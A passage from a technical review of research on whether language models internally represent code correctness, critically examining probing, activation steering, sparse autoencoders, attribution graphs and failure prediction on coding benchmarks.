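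Directions from other data usually did worse. CodeLlama's score on BigCodeBench fell from 50% to 26% with the MBPP+ direction, close to guessing. The synthetic pairs gave the most erratic results. For Qwen2.5-Coder, they gave the best score in the table on HumanEval (63%) and one well below guessing on BigCodeBench (12%), where the direction must have tended to score wrong programs higher than right ones. Harder tasks might weaken a direction that tracked correctness, but they should not reverse it.

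### Correct code or unfamiliar code

The table's most unusual results are for token confidence on BigCodeBench. It found the reference solution only 5 to 6% of the time, while a score unrelated to correctness would find it 25% of the time. All four models nearly always gave a higher probability to at least one of the wrong programs, so having the highest probability was evidence that a program was wrong. Discarding the most probable program and picking one of the other three at random would be right about 31% of the time, better than CodeLlama and OpenCoder did with their MBPP+ directions.

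A likely reason is that the reference solution is the only one of the four programs that a language model did not write as an attempt at the task, so unlike the wrong programs, it doesn't look like what a model would write. A direction fitted on these pairs could then find the correct program by its style without ever detecting an error. This is an inference that Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues neither make nor test. In the follow-up, though, Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the paired programs can differ in algorithm, structure and naming as well as in the fault. In the odd-values example, the right program is a one-line comprehension, while the wrong one uses a loop and a variable called `sum_of_odd_elements`.

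Research on machine-written code and text makes the inference plausible. *Show and Tell* (2025) cites studies in which code from language models differed measurably in style from human code, even when the models' code passed its tests. *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (2024) found that correct model-written programs on HumanEval+ typically had fewer lines than the reference solutions but slightly higher complexity.

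The tested models' predictions can also reflect such differences. In *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning*, Ashkenazi, Brenner and colleagues (2025) ran CodeLlama 7B, one of the models in the table, on solutions to MBPP tasks written by humans and by seven language models. They measured the average entropy of its predictions over the code tokens. Entropy separated human from model-written code with an average AUC of 0.92 when the input included the task description, as it did in the four-candidate experiment, and 0.56 when it did not.

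*RepreGuard* (2025) used almost the same method as Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues to distinguish human-written from machine-written prose, with an average AUC of 0.95. It subtracts the hidden states of paired texts, takes principal components of the differences and projects new texts onto them, but it averages over tokens and layers instead of using a single token and layer. The method can therefore find a direction for authorship when the pairs differ in authorship, at least in prose.

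The low token confidence could also come from what the reference solutions do, rather than from their style. Three strong models all failed every BigCodeBench task in this experiment, and some task descriptions may suggest a different program from the one the tests require. Even then, the direction could succeed by picking the program that a model would be least likely to write.

The comparison also favors the direction because the researchers used labeled pairs to set its sign, but always treated higher token confidence as evidence of correctness. They could have used the same labels to set a rule that prefers less probable programs on BigCodeBench. How well this would have worked depends on how often the reference solution was the least probable of the four, which they don't report.

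### Ranking ten attempts by the same model

In the second experiment, each model wrote ten programs per task, so authorship couldn't help tell right programs from wrong ones. This setup is also closer to how a developer would use the method. The test tasks were the same as before, 121 from HumanEval and 367 from BigCodeBench. The researchers ranked the programs with the directions from the first experiment and compared the results with random choice, token confidence, stated confidence and RankEF, a separate model trained to rank programs using the results of running code.

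The table shows how often the top-ranked program was correct on BigCodeBench, in percent.

| Model | Random choice | RankEF | Token confidence | Direction from BigCodeBench | Direction from MBPP+ | Direction from synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| CodeLlama | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
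| OpenCoder | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 8.2 | 8.4 |

The BigCodeBench direction, which had worked best in the first experiment, did worse than random choice for all four models. The counts are small, however. For Mistral, it found a correct program on five of 367 tasks (1.4%), against 13 for random choice. Over all four models, the BigCodeBench direction found a correct program in 51 of 1,468 rankings, random choice in 68, the MBPP+ direction in 76 and the synthetic direction in 81. Differences this small could be due to chance, so they don't show that the BigCodeBench direction is worse than random choice. But there is no sign that it is better, although it had picked the reference solution more than half of the time on the same tasks.

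This would be expected if the direction mostly separated BigCodeBench's reference solutions from model-written code. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues instead suggest that directions from the same benchmark pick up details of its data, while directions from other sources capture more general features. They also think that a model's internal signal may be more consistent on programs it wrote itself. The two explanations overlap because the style of the reference solutions is one of the details of the benchmark's data.

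Few programs were correct in this experiment because stronger models had failed these tasks, so even a useful direction would have had few correct programs to rank first. Correct programs were much more common on HumanEval. There, across the four models, the top-ranked program was correct in 273 of 484 rankings with the HumanEval direction and 288 with the synthetic one, compared with 260 for random choice and 278 for token confidence. With the MBPP+ direction, it was correct in only 199, mainly because Qwen2.5-Coder's success rate was 28%, compared with 65% for random choice.

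The HumanEval direction's entire lead over random choice also comes from Qwen2.5-Coder. When this direction ranked that model's programs, the top one was correct 85% of the time. But ranking by token confidence reached 80%, and a single attempt at a lower sampling temperature, with no ranking, also reached 85%. The ten candidates were sampled at a temperature of 1, so ranking may mostly have removed errors that the high temperature introduced.

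Style, such as the number of comments, could still matter among programs by the same model. In *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, incorrect programs tended to contain more comments than correct ones. A direction that tracked the number of comments could therefore rank a model's own attempts better than chance without detecting any errors.

### Five picks against one

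Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues put more weight on whether the top five programs include a correct one than on whether the first is correct. On BigCodeBench, OpenCoder solved 11.4% of the tasks in a single attempt at low temperature, while the top five programs under its synthetic direction included a correct one for 21.0%. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the corresponding figures were 7.4% and, with the BigCodeBench direction, 16.9%.

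Much of this increase would happen with any ranking, because five programs have more chances to pass than one. If c of the ten programs are correct, the probability that k random picks include at least one of them is

1 − C(10 − c, k) / C(10, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct program, a single random pick finds it 10% of the time and five picks find it 50% of the time. With two correct programs, the probabilities are 20% and 78%. A ranking method therefore has to beat five random picks to show that the order of the programs contains information.

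On HumanEval, Mistral solved 34.7% of the tasks in a single attempt. When its ten programs for each task were ranked by its HumanEval direction, the top five included a correct one for 64.5% of the tasks, almost 30 percentage points more. At least one of the ten was correct for 67.8% of the tasks, and a single random pick was correct for 38.0%. If that pick was representative, five random picks would have included a correct program for at least 51% of the tasks, however the correct programs were spread over them. More than half of the increase would then have come from looking at five programs instead of one.

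The researchers report in their introduction that the strongest version of their method improved on a single attempt by 51.1% on average on BigCodeBench, compared with 32.5% for random selection. Random selection's gain must come from getting several picks, because it doesn't make better choices. The method found a correct program about 14% more often than random selection did (1.511 / 1.325 ≈ 1.14). This figure may be slightly too high, because they identified the strongest version after seeing the results. They note that only a few of the differences between ranking methods were statistically significant.

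### The case for an internal signal

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues conclude that language models develop an internal representation of code correctness. They acknowledge that they have not shown whether it is an understanding of the program's logic or a response to surface patterns that go along with correctness. They present the method as a lightweight way to decide which programs to check first, not as a replacement for tests. Reproducing RankEF took 162 hours on a GPU and another ten on a CPU, whereas fitting a direction and choosing its layer took less than four seconds on average. Scoring the candidates for a task took 0.4 seconds with the direction and 0.2 seconds with RankEF.

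The synthetic pairs provide the best evidence for the paper's conclusion. Llama-3.2-11B wrote both programs in each pair, so a direction fitted on them can't reflect a difference between reference solutions and model-written code. It still found the correct program on HumanEval 63% of the time for Qwen2.5-Coder and 48% for OpenCoder, significantly more often than token confidence or stated confidence. In the second experiment, it also had the highest total of the three directions on both benchmarks.

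This evidence is also limited, because five pairs are very few and the synthetic direction did no better than guessing for CodeLlama on HumanEval. A model that writes a wrong program on purpose may also make cruder mistakes than one trying to solve the task, or leave other signs that the errors were deliberate. A cleaner test would use pairs that differ only in a single fault, and Ribeiro and colleagues built such pairs for the follow-up.

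## Whether the correctness direction is stable and whether the model uses it

If hidden states contain a direction for correctness, researchers should find much the same direction whichever method they use, and moving a hidden state along it should change how well the model writes code. In August 2026, Ribeiro and colleagues tested how much the direction depends on the method, using the same four models and two benchmarks as the original experiments and much of the same data. Other teams have changed the hidden states and examined the effect on the code.

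### 576 ways to look for the direction

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues had found their direction with principal component analysis and read the hidden state at the last token. The alternative to principal components is the difference of class means:

v = (average hidden state of right programs) − (average hidden state of wrong programs).

When each right program has one wrong partner, the difference between the class means equals the average difference d̄, which principal component analysis subtracts first. In the earlier example, where the right program was always 4 higher in the first dimension, the class means give (4, 0), the direction that the first principal component missed. The drawback is that class means keep every average difference between the two groups, so if the right programs also tend to be shorter, the direction partly measures length.

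Ribeiro and colleagues combined each method with two ways of reading the hidden states, at the last token or averaged over the whole program. They took two prompts from the original experiments, a neutral prompt that contains only the task and the program, and a concept prompt that asks about correctness. They added a function prompt, which tells the model to write a correct implementation when a correct program follows and an incorrect one when an incorrect program follows. Because the function prompt reveals whether the program is correct, they used it only to find directions, not to score programs.

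With three sources of training pairs, two test benchmarks and four models, this makes 576 configurations. As before, the task was to choose the benchmark's reference solution from four candidates, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Using class means was the only choice that did better on average on both benchmarks. When the training pairs came from the same benchmark as the test, class means averaged 56.7% on BigCodeBench and 52.8% on HumanEval, while principal components averaged about 47% on each. The best way to read the hidden states depended on the benchmark. With class means and neutral prompts, averaging over the program scored 71 to 77% on BigCodeBench, while the last token alone scored 48 to 54%. On HumanEval, the last token scored 65 to 75% and averaging scored 50 to 64%. A developer who tuned the method on one benchmark would have picked the worse option for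 the other. AutoProbe avoids this problem by learning which hidden states to use.

Even the prompt's formatting seems to matter. The original configuration scored 50 to 56% on BigCodeBench in the first paper but only 40 to 43% in the new experiments. Ribeiro and colleagues could reproduce the published results, so the most likely reason for the drop is that they formatted the new prompts with the models' chat templates instead of plain text.

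### Directions from other data

On BigCodeBench, average accuracy across all configurations was 52% with training pairs from the same benchmark, 35% with pairs from MBPP+ and 22% with synthetic pairs. On HumanEval, the averages for the same three sources were 50%, 43% and 42%. The source of the training pairs accounts for 75% of the variation in accuracy on BigCodeBench but 18% on HumanEval, where the model and the method of constructing the direction matter more.

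Class means also lose their advantage on BigCodeBench when the pairs come from MBPP+, with both methods averaging about 35%. Class means may have done well partly by picking up features of BigCodeBench's own data, such as the style of its reference solutions. Averaging over the whole program might help for the same reason, since style shows in every line, though Ribeiro and colleagues did not test this.

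The 22% average for synthetic pairs is close to guessing, but many of the individual results, which range from 9.5% to 36%, are not. A direction that finds the reference solution only one time in ten consistently scores wrong programs higher, so the average includes some directions that point the wrong way.

On HumanEval, synthetic pairs gave 60 to 71% for all four models with class means, the last token and neutral prompts. The style of reference solutions can't explain this, because the synthetic pairs contain no reference solutions. This is better evidence for a correctness signal than the original experiments provided, although choosing the configuration after seeing the results makes it look somewhat stronger than it is. But on BigCodeBench, the same configuration scored 23 to 32% with synthetic pairs and 19 to 23% with pairs from MBPP+.

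The signal therefore transfers to HumanEval's simple functions but not to the harder BigCodeBench. This may be partly because HumanEval's wrong programs came from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, which may make cruder mistakes than the much stronger models that wrote BigCodeBench's wrong programs.

### Programs that differ in a single fault

The ordinary training pairs differ in much more than the bug. Ribeiro and colleagues expected a clearer direction from pairs that differ only in the bug, so they built such pairs from the benchmarks' reference solutions. They applied one small edit at a time, choosing from 20 kinds, such as changing + to −, changing == to !=, deleting a statement or returning `None`. They then ran the tests and kept only the edited programs that failed, which left 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

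The researchers also made a second set of pairs to vary how the code was written. They had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rewrite the broken programs without changing their behavior, for example by renaming variables, and kept the rewrites that still failed in the same way.

The direction detected this kind of damage on tasks that were not in the training data. It scored the reference solution above its broken copy in 83.3% of pairs on BigCodeBench and 71.6% on HumanEval, where guessing would score 50%. The table shows, in percent, how well such directions worked for choosing among the four ordinary candidates. All results use class means and are averages over models, prompts and ways of reading the hidden states.

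| Training pairs | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, same benchmark | 56.7 | 52.8 |
| Ordinary pairs, MBPP+ | 35.2 | 44.4 |
| Synthetic pairs | 21.5 | 42.6 |
| Single-fault pairs, same benchmark | 19.6 | 47.6 |
| Single-fault pairs with rewrites, same benchmark | 19.0 | 48.5 |
| Single-fault pairs, other benchmark | 22.2 | 29.8 |

On BigCodeBench, the single-fault direction did worse than guessing. It must work much less well on ordinary wrong programs than on broken copies, because the added difficulty of choosing among four programs instead of two can't explain the result. If the direction still ranked the correct program above each wrong one 83.3% of the time, each wrong program would rank higher 16.7% of the time. At least one of the three would then rank higher no more than about 50% of the time, so the direction would pick the correct program at least about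 half the time.

Part of the problem is the choice of layer, because the layer that best separates reference solutions from broken copies is not the best one for comparing independent attempts. When Ribeiro and colleagues chose the layer using other BigCodeBench tasks, accuracy rose from 19.6% to 32.9%, better than guessing but still 24 percentage points below the result with ordinary pairs.

### Why the single-fault direction fails on BigCodeBench

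The injected bugs may be unlike real ones. Ribeiro and colleagues made sure that each edit suited the types of the values, but not that a programmer or a model would plausibly make the mistake. They cite research in which bug detectors trained on injected faults did poorly on real bugs. A strong model that fails a BigCodeBench task may have misread the requirements or misused a library, and neither error looks much like a deleted statement.

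Another possibility is that the ordinary direction relies on more than the bug. In ordinary pairs, a person usually wrote the right program and a model wrote the wrong one. Single-fault pairs remove this difference and most others. If the ordinary direction mostly distinguished reference solutions by their style, it would fail on single-fault pairs, as it did on BigCodeBench.

The rewrites are some evidence against this explanation. Only the wrong programs have rewrites, and a model wrote the rewrites, so these pairs again differ in authorship. If that difference were enough to identify reference solutions, adding the rewrites should have raised accuracy on BigCodeBench, but it stayed at about 19%. This isn't conclusive, because a program with renamed variables still has the structure of the reference solution and may not resemble a model's own attempt.

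Another possibility, which Ribeiro and colleagues don't discuss, is that the direction measures how natural the code looks. Deleting a statement or swapping an operator usually makes a working program look less natural. On BigCodeBench, though, the reference solution is rarely the most natural-looking candidate, judging by its low token confidence in the original experiments. A direction that scored natural-looking code higher would therefore tend to rank wrong programs first, which could explain a result below 25%. Measuring token confidence on the broken copies would test this.

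None of these explanations requires the direction to be useless. On HumanEval, accuracy was only five points lower on single-fault pairs than on ordinary ones, and Qwen2.5-Coder still chose the right program 61% of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that distinguishing a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different skill from judging independent attempts.

Comparing two edited programs would rule out oddness more directly. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) made small edits to working programs and compared the ones that still passed with the ones that failed. They used diffusion language models, which start with a masked program and fill in and revise its tokens over several steps. In DiffuCoder, which has about 7 billion parameters, a class-means direction separated the two groups within each task with an AUC of 0.67 on MBPP+ and 0.69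 on HumanEval+. These AUCs are slightly too high because the researchers chose the best layer on the same data. They suggest that hidden states contain information about small bugs, but less than one would expect from the 83.3% result.

### What changing a hidden state can show

A probe can succeed by reading information that the model never uses. To find out whether a direction affects the code, researchers use activation steering. While the model writes, they add a multiple of the direction to its hidden states at a chosen layer:

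h′ = h + αv

The model continues with h′ instead of h. α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes the other way. If the model then solves more tasks, the push must have changed something that affects correctness. Even a probe result with a very high AUC cannot establish this.

Steering still doesn't show that v represents correctness, because it also changes anything else v represents. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (Rahman, Guha and Menon, 2026) used class means to change which programming language or library a model chose. Steering along a correctness direction could similarly raise the pass rate by making the model format its answers properly or choose a more familiar library, without improving its understanding of the task.

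Breaking code is also much easier than repairing it. A large enough push in almost any direction will produce bad programs, so researchers need to compare their direction with random ones of the same length. They also need to count the right programs that steering breaks. If p is the original pass rate,

change in pass rate = (1 − p) × share of wrong programs repaired − p × share of right programs broken.

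Steering is unreliable even for properties simpler than correctness. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a 2025 paper on steering with class means, cites work in which the effects of steering varied greatly between behaviors and were sometimes the opposite of what researchers intended. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), the effect can also depend on the prompt, the dataset and the layer.

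### Pushing models towards correct code

*Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* (ICML 2026) makes the strongest claim that models use a correctness direction. The researchers studied two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They found a direction by contrasting right and wrong programs and tested it on MBPP+. Adding the direction raised the pass rate by up to 15.6% for the smaller model and 11.0% for the larger one, and subtracting it lowered the rate by up to 12.9% and 11.7%. They conclude that correctness lies along a single axis and that this axis affects what the model writes.

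The gains are more informative than the losses, since it is easy to make a model perform worse. But they are the largest gains observed, and the best of many settings usually looks better than it would on new tasks. They also don't show that the direction represents correctness itself, because a direction that improved some habit of the model could have the same effect. The paper also reports that a direction that separates right from wrong programs well is not necessarily good for steering.

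Miglani and colleagues found such a direction in DiffuCoder. Without steering, the model's pass rate was 43.3%. Steering along ten random directions gave an average of 42.9%, steering towards passing programs gave 38.8%, and steering towards failing ones gave 29.8%. A second experiment on 30 tasks counted how many programs passed and how many compiled.

| Change to DiffuCoder's hidden states | Passed | Compiled |
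|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 26 |
| Towards passing programs | 14 | 24 |
| Towards failing programs | 5 | 16 |
| Random direction, added | 15 | 22 |
| Random direction, subtracted | 14 | 24 |
| Direction optimised on reference solutions | 5 | 9 |

The push towards failing programs did far more damage than a random push of the same size, so the direction is connected to something the model's performance depends on. But ten fewer programs compiled, which suggests that much of the damage was to basic code writing rather than to the programs' logic. The researchers had adjusted the direction in the last row to make reference solutions more probable, but pushing along it still made the model much worse at writing its own programs.

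Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general signal of "correct" may be too vague to repair a program. One failing program needs a different boundary condition and another needs a different algorithm, and a single direction can't supply both. Reading the hidden states also wasn't clearly better than using token confidence for Qwen2.5-Coder, which the researchers added for comparison and tested on a different sample of MBPP+ tasks. The probe had an AUC of 0.68, and token confidence had an AUC of 0.70.

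Steering worked better on hardware designs. In *CASS-RTL*, Akyash, Mashnoor and colleagues (2026) steered models that write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. They first looked for attention heads that respond to errors. They measured how much each head's attention differed between a correct and an incorrect design for the same task, then subtracted how much it differed between two correct designs written differently. A head that responds only to style should score about zero.

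They then moved the outputs of the best heads part of the way towards their average for correct designs. On the VerilogEval benchmark, this raised the pass rate from 18.2% to 28.8% for CodeLlama 7B and from 37.1% to 48.7% for a 14B Qwen model. A simpler method, which adds class-means directions at 30 heads, reached 24.3% for CodeLlama and 44.8% for Qwen. On CVDP, a harder benchmark, the full method's gains were smaller, from 3.8% to 5.1% for CodeLlama and from 10.2% to 16.6% for Qwen.

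Akyash and colleagues also switched off the chosen heads, which lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of random heads. This is good evidence that the heads matter for writing working designs, but weaker evidence that they represent correctness, because switching off heads that handle Verilog syntax would have the same effect.

The steering method leaves a similar doubt. Akyash and colleagues subtract the averages of the correct and incorrect designs before they find the dimensions to steer in, so these dimensions capture how designs vary within each group and don't necessarily capture how the groups differ. Pulling the model towards the average of the correct designs may help by making its behavior more typical, much as a lower sampling temperature does. Pulling it towards the average of the incorrect designs would test whether the choice of average matters.

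Researchers can search more thoroughly in a small model trained from scratch. *ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters on an arithmetic puzzle. The model combines six numbers to reach a target and can backtrack from dead ends. By the end of an attempt, probes predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUC of about 0.94.

The researchers then steered the model with probe weights, class means and directions optimised to make right answers more probable. They varied the layer, the token, the strength and the number of attention heads, and found no setting that reliably helped. When they steered attention heads, no setting repaired more than five of 256 answers, and repairing five meant breaking three or four others. The puzzle is not code, but the results show that being able to read correctness from hidden states can be of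 little help in improving it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single direction in hidden-state space can mix several properties. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting a hidden state x as a sum of many learned directions:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_n d_n + b

Each d is the direction of one feature, each a is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. There are far more features than numbers in the hidden state, but training keeps nearly all the features at zero for any one token. Ideally, each feature then stands for a single property.

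Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the features of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, for signs of correctness. The model wrote one program for each MBPP task, and Tahimic and Cheng read its hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before it had written any code. Their features can therefore only separate tasks the model solves from tasks it fails.

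The feature that best predicted failure had an F1 of 0.821. Flagging every program as wrong would have given 0.824, because the model failed 70.1% of the tasks. The feature's AUC was about 0.6. Tahimic and Cheng nevertheless describe it as a reliable error alarm. They also take the rise in its F1 to 0.986 at higher sampling temperatures as a sign of robustness, but more programs fail at those temperatures, so the F1 from flagging every program would rise too.

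The steering experiment used a different feature, one that was active more often on tasks the model solved. The steering strength was chosen to repair as many programs as possible. Steering repaired 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the right ones. With a pass rate of 29.9%, that corresponds to 11 of 272 wrong programs and 17 of 116 right ones, so the number of working programs fell from 116 to 110.

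One of the repaired programs was supposed to count how often each character appears in a string. The original version set every count to zero and stopped, while the steered version counted the characters. Tahimic and Cheng propose steering only when the alarm predicts an error, which would protect programs that already work. But the precision and recall they report imply that the alarm goes off for about 98% of programs, so it would protect almost none of the working ones.

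They also changed the model's weights so that it could no longer write anything along the steering feature's direction. This broke 83.6% of the programs that had been right, compared with 19.0% when they removed an unrelated feature. The model clearly needs this direction, but it may need it to write any code, right or wrong. Many of the broken outputs were only comments or empty strings, and adding the direction makes spaces, tabs and comment marks more probable.

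In the same experiment, removing the unrelated feature repaired 5.5% of the wrong programs, more than steering towards correctness did. Small changes to a model will turn some failures into passes by chance, particularly on tasks where it was close to a working solution, so the repairs from steering may not be specific to the correctness direction.

### Attribution graphs

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, studied how features influence each other instead of looking for a direction. They used the instruction-tuned version of the same Gemma model and replaced part of each layer with a transcoder, a network that approximates that part's computation using sparse features. For each line of code, they calculated how much every active feature contributed to later features and to the model's next token. They represented the results as an attribution graph, with features as points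 and contributions as weighted connections.

Numbers such as the count of active features, how densely they were connected and how uncertain the output was summarised each graph. A set of decision trees used these numbers to predict whether the line was correct. On MBPP tasks, the AUC was 0.80 for Python, 0.68 for Java and 0.72 for C++. Token confidence and Chain-of-Embedding scored no higher than 0.59 in any language.

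The labels make these results hard to interpret. Instead of running tests, He and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each line and told it to mark every line after the first violation of the task as wrong, even if the line itself was fine. Later lines are therefore labeled wrong more often, and their graphs cover more text and probably contain more active features, so the classifier could do well by estimating how far into the program a line is. This could also explain why the AUC rose from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines, which He and colleagues attribute to richer information inside the model. Comparing lines at the same position would separate the two explanations.

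The classifiers transferred poorly between languages, although the tasks were the same. When tested on Python, classifiers trained on Java had an AUC of 0.55, and those trained on C++ had an AUC of 0.53. The best transfer was from Python to Java, with an AUC of 0.62. These scores are higher than those of the most basic confidence measure, which He and colleagues take as evidence of universal signs of error. But most of what the classifiers learned was specific to one language.

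To test causation, the researchers used a model's mistake in writing a binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list to find a value. The model wrote `high = mid` where it needed `high = mid - 1`, a mistake that can make the loop run forever. In the graph for this line, the researchers found a feature that they interpret as a tendency towards greedy matching. When they set the feature to zero and ran the model again, the model wrote the correct line and finished a working program.

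This shows that the feature influenced this line, but not that it causes errors in general or that the classifier's graph measurements identify causes. The two versions differ by only a few characters, and if the model was already close to producing the right one, switching off many other features might have had the same effect. He and colleagues mention other successful repairs but don't report how often the method failed or how many correct lines it would break.

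Steering a model away from a specific kind of mistake may still be more promising than steering it towards correctness in general. Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, studied how models predict the types of values in a program, such as whether a variable holds a number or a string. They found that models have an internal mechanism for this task that often fails to activate on unfamiliar programs, and that steering can correct the resulting errors. Steering worked in five models, and Python and TypeScript shared the same mechanism. Steering in a single direction can be enough to correct a type prediction because there is one right answer and a small set of alternatives, while a program that fails its tests can need almost any change.

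## Predicting failure on contest problems before any code is written

In June 2026, Di Cicco tested whether a model's hidden states indicate failure when it has only read the task, using contest problems that are harder than the exercises in HumanEval and MBPP. If they do, a developer can act on the warning without waiting for a program that won't work. Because there is no code yet, a probe at this stage can only pick up information about the task and how the model processes it, not bugs.

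### One vector from each prompt

Di Cicco fitted a logistic regression probe to hidden states from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, using one per task, taken at the last token of the prompt, for 444 LiveCodeBench tasks. Each split held out a fifth of the tasks for testing, and nested cross-validation ensured that these tasks weren't used to choose the layer. The probe's AUC averaged 0.881 over 50 splits, with a reported uncertainty of ±0.008.

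The reported uncertainty of ±0.008 is too small to show how the probe's performance might vary on new tasks. Di Cicco at first reported that the model solved 62 of 444 tasks (14.0%) on its first attempt. At that rate, a test set of 89 tasks contains about 12 successes, so its AUC could easily differ by 0.06 from one split to the next. The ±0.008 probably describes the precision of the average over 50 splits, but every split draws on the same 62 successes. By a standard approximation, having so few successes creates an uncertainty of about ±0.03. The result is still far above guessing with this larger uncertainty.

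### Removing prompt length from the hidden states

Long problem statements may describe harder problems, so a probe could do well by estimating the length of the prompt. Di Cicco tested this by residualization, which removes the part of each hidden state that length can predict. For each of the 2,560 dimensions, he fitted a straight line that predicts the dimension's value from the number of tokens in the prompt:

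predicted value = a + b × prompt length.

He then subtracted the predicted value from the actual value to get the residual. Suppose one dimension rises by 0.002 for each extra token. A prompt 200 tokens longer than average would then have a predicted value 0.4 above average. If its actual value is 1.0 above average, the residual is 0.6. After doing this for every dimension, he trained and tested the probe on the residuals.

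The residuals of each dimension have no correlation with length across the tasks used to fit the lines. Neither does any weighted sum of them, so a linear probe can't recover length by combining dimensions. A curved relationship could remain, for example if a dimension were high for both very short and very long prompts. This probably matters little here, because none of the nonlinear models that Di Cicco tried on length alone predicted success better than a logistic regression, which had an AUC of 0.657.

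With statement length removed, the probe's AUC was 0.842, so it kept about 90% of its advantage over random guessing. The lost 10% may include real signal, because if longer statements describe harder problems, removing length also removes some information about which tasks the model will fail. But the procedure removes only length, so the residuals still contain differences in difficulty between statements of equal length, which can be large.

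### The revised results

Di Cicco has lowered these figures since the paper first appeared. In the original abstract, the AUC was 0.931 for the probe, 0.911 after removing length and 0.754 for length alone. The AUC for length alone fell the most, so the probe's lead over it grew from 0.177 to 0.224. The main finding still holds, although the signal is weaker than Di Cicco first reported.

A second finding in the original abstract, that successful repairs leave a geometric sign in the hidden states, did not hold up. When a program failed, the model received its own code and the error output and tried again. Di Cicco measured how the hidden state changed between the first attempt and the repair, and averaged this change over 108 successful repairs and 138 unsuccessful ones. The difference between the two averages had a length of 14.22. He shuffled the success labels 1,000 times, and no shuffle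 produced a difference as large.

The two groups of repairs also differed in ways that affect the prompt. The failed program averaged 178 tokens in successful repairs and 297 in unsuccessful ones. The successful group also had more programs that had crashed and fewer that had given a wrong answer. When Di Cicco removed the linear effects of the prompt's growth, the failed program's length and the type of failure, the difference shrank to 7.13, still well above the shuffled average of 3.77. The same adjustment lowered the cosine similarity between directions computed on two halves of the data from 0.850 to 0.581, where 1 means the directions are identical.

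Di Cicco now thinks the question can't be answered with this data because too few repairs succeeded. Since 108 successes would not be especially few, the revision probably changed which repairs count as successful, not just how he interpreted them. Later attempts offered little to study even in the original data, where the second, third and fourth repairs produced only 7, 2 and 2 successes.

### How much difficulty alone can explain

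LiveCodeBench sorts its problems into easy, medium and hard. *Multi-LCB* (2026), which extends the benchmark to other programming languages, shows that pass rates fall considerably from the easy problems to the hard ones. A probe that detected only a problem's tier could therefore reach a high AUC. For example, if a model attempted 100 tasks in each tier once and passed 80% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 5% of the hard ones, that probe's AUC would be about 0.85.

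| Tier (invented example) | Programs that pass | Programs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 20 |
| Medium | 30 | 70 |
| Hard | 5 | 95 |

The score is 3 for every easy task, 2 for every medium task and 1 for every hard one. The 115 passing and 185 failing programs form 21,275 pairs of one passing and one failing program. The passing program scores higher when its task is from an easier tier. This happens in 80 × (70 + 95) = 13,200 pairs where it solves an easy task and the other program fails a medium or hard one, and in 30 × 95 = 2,850 pairs where it solves a medium task and the other fails a hard one. In another 4,175 pairs, both tasks are from the same tier, so the programs tie. In the remaining 1,050 pairs, the passing program's task is from a harder tier, so it scores lower.

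 Counting each tie as half, the AUC is

(13,200 + 2,850 + 2,087.5) / 21,275 ≈ 0.85.

A score based only on a task's tier would still come close to Di Cicco's 0.881. Its AUC within each tier would be exactly 0.5, because every task in a tier would have the same score. In this example, a score that still separated the tiers would need an AUC of only about 0.65 within each tier to reach 0.88.

Di Cicco calculates his AUCs over all 444 tasks and doesn't break them down by tier, so we can't tell how much of the 0.881 comes from separating easy problems from hard ones. He could use the benchmark's tier labels to find out, either by calculating an AUC within each tier or by subtracting each tier's average hidden state before training the probe, as he did for length.

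The limit on answer length may have given the probe another shortcut. The model could generate at most 1,024 tokens per attempt, so if it worked through a hard problem in words before writing code, it may have run out of space and failed a task it could have solved. This is an inference, but if it is correct, the probe partly predicted which problems call for long answers. Removing the effect of prompt length would not correct for that.

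### Difficulty in the hidden states

The hidden states do contain information about difficulty. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 500 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, to predict how hard human contestants had found them. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order matches the true order and 0 when the two are unrelated. The highest correlation was 0.81, for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For Qwen3-4B, an earlier version of Di Cicco's model, it was 0.695.

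These figures are slightly too high because Lugoloobi and Russell chose the best layer and token on the same data. But half of the best Codeforces probes used the last token of the prompt, as Di Cicco's probe does. A probe trained on that token to predict success could easily learn to estimate difficulty instead.

Lugoloobi and Russell also steered a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, along a difficulty direction. Steering it towards "easy" made its answers shorter and more often correct. In one example, the unsteered model repeated a fragment of a word until it reached its length limit, while the steered model solved the problem. The direction came from difficulty ratings, without any labels for right and wrong answers, so a gain from steering is weak evidence that a direction represents correctness.

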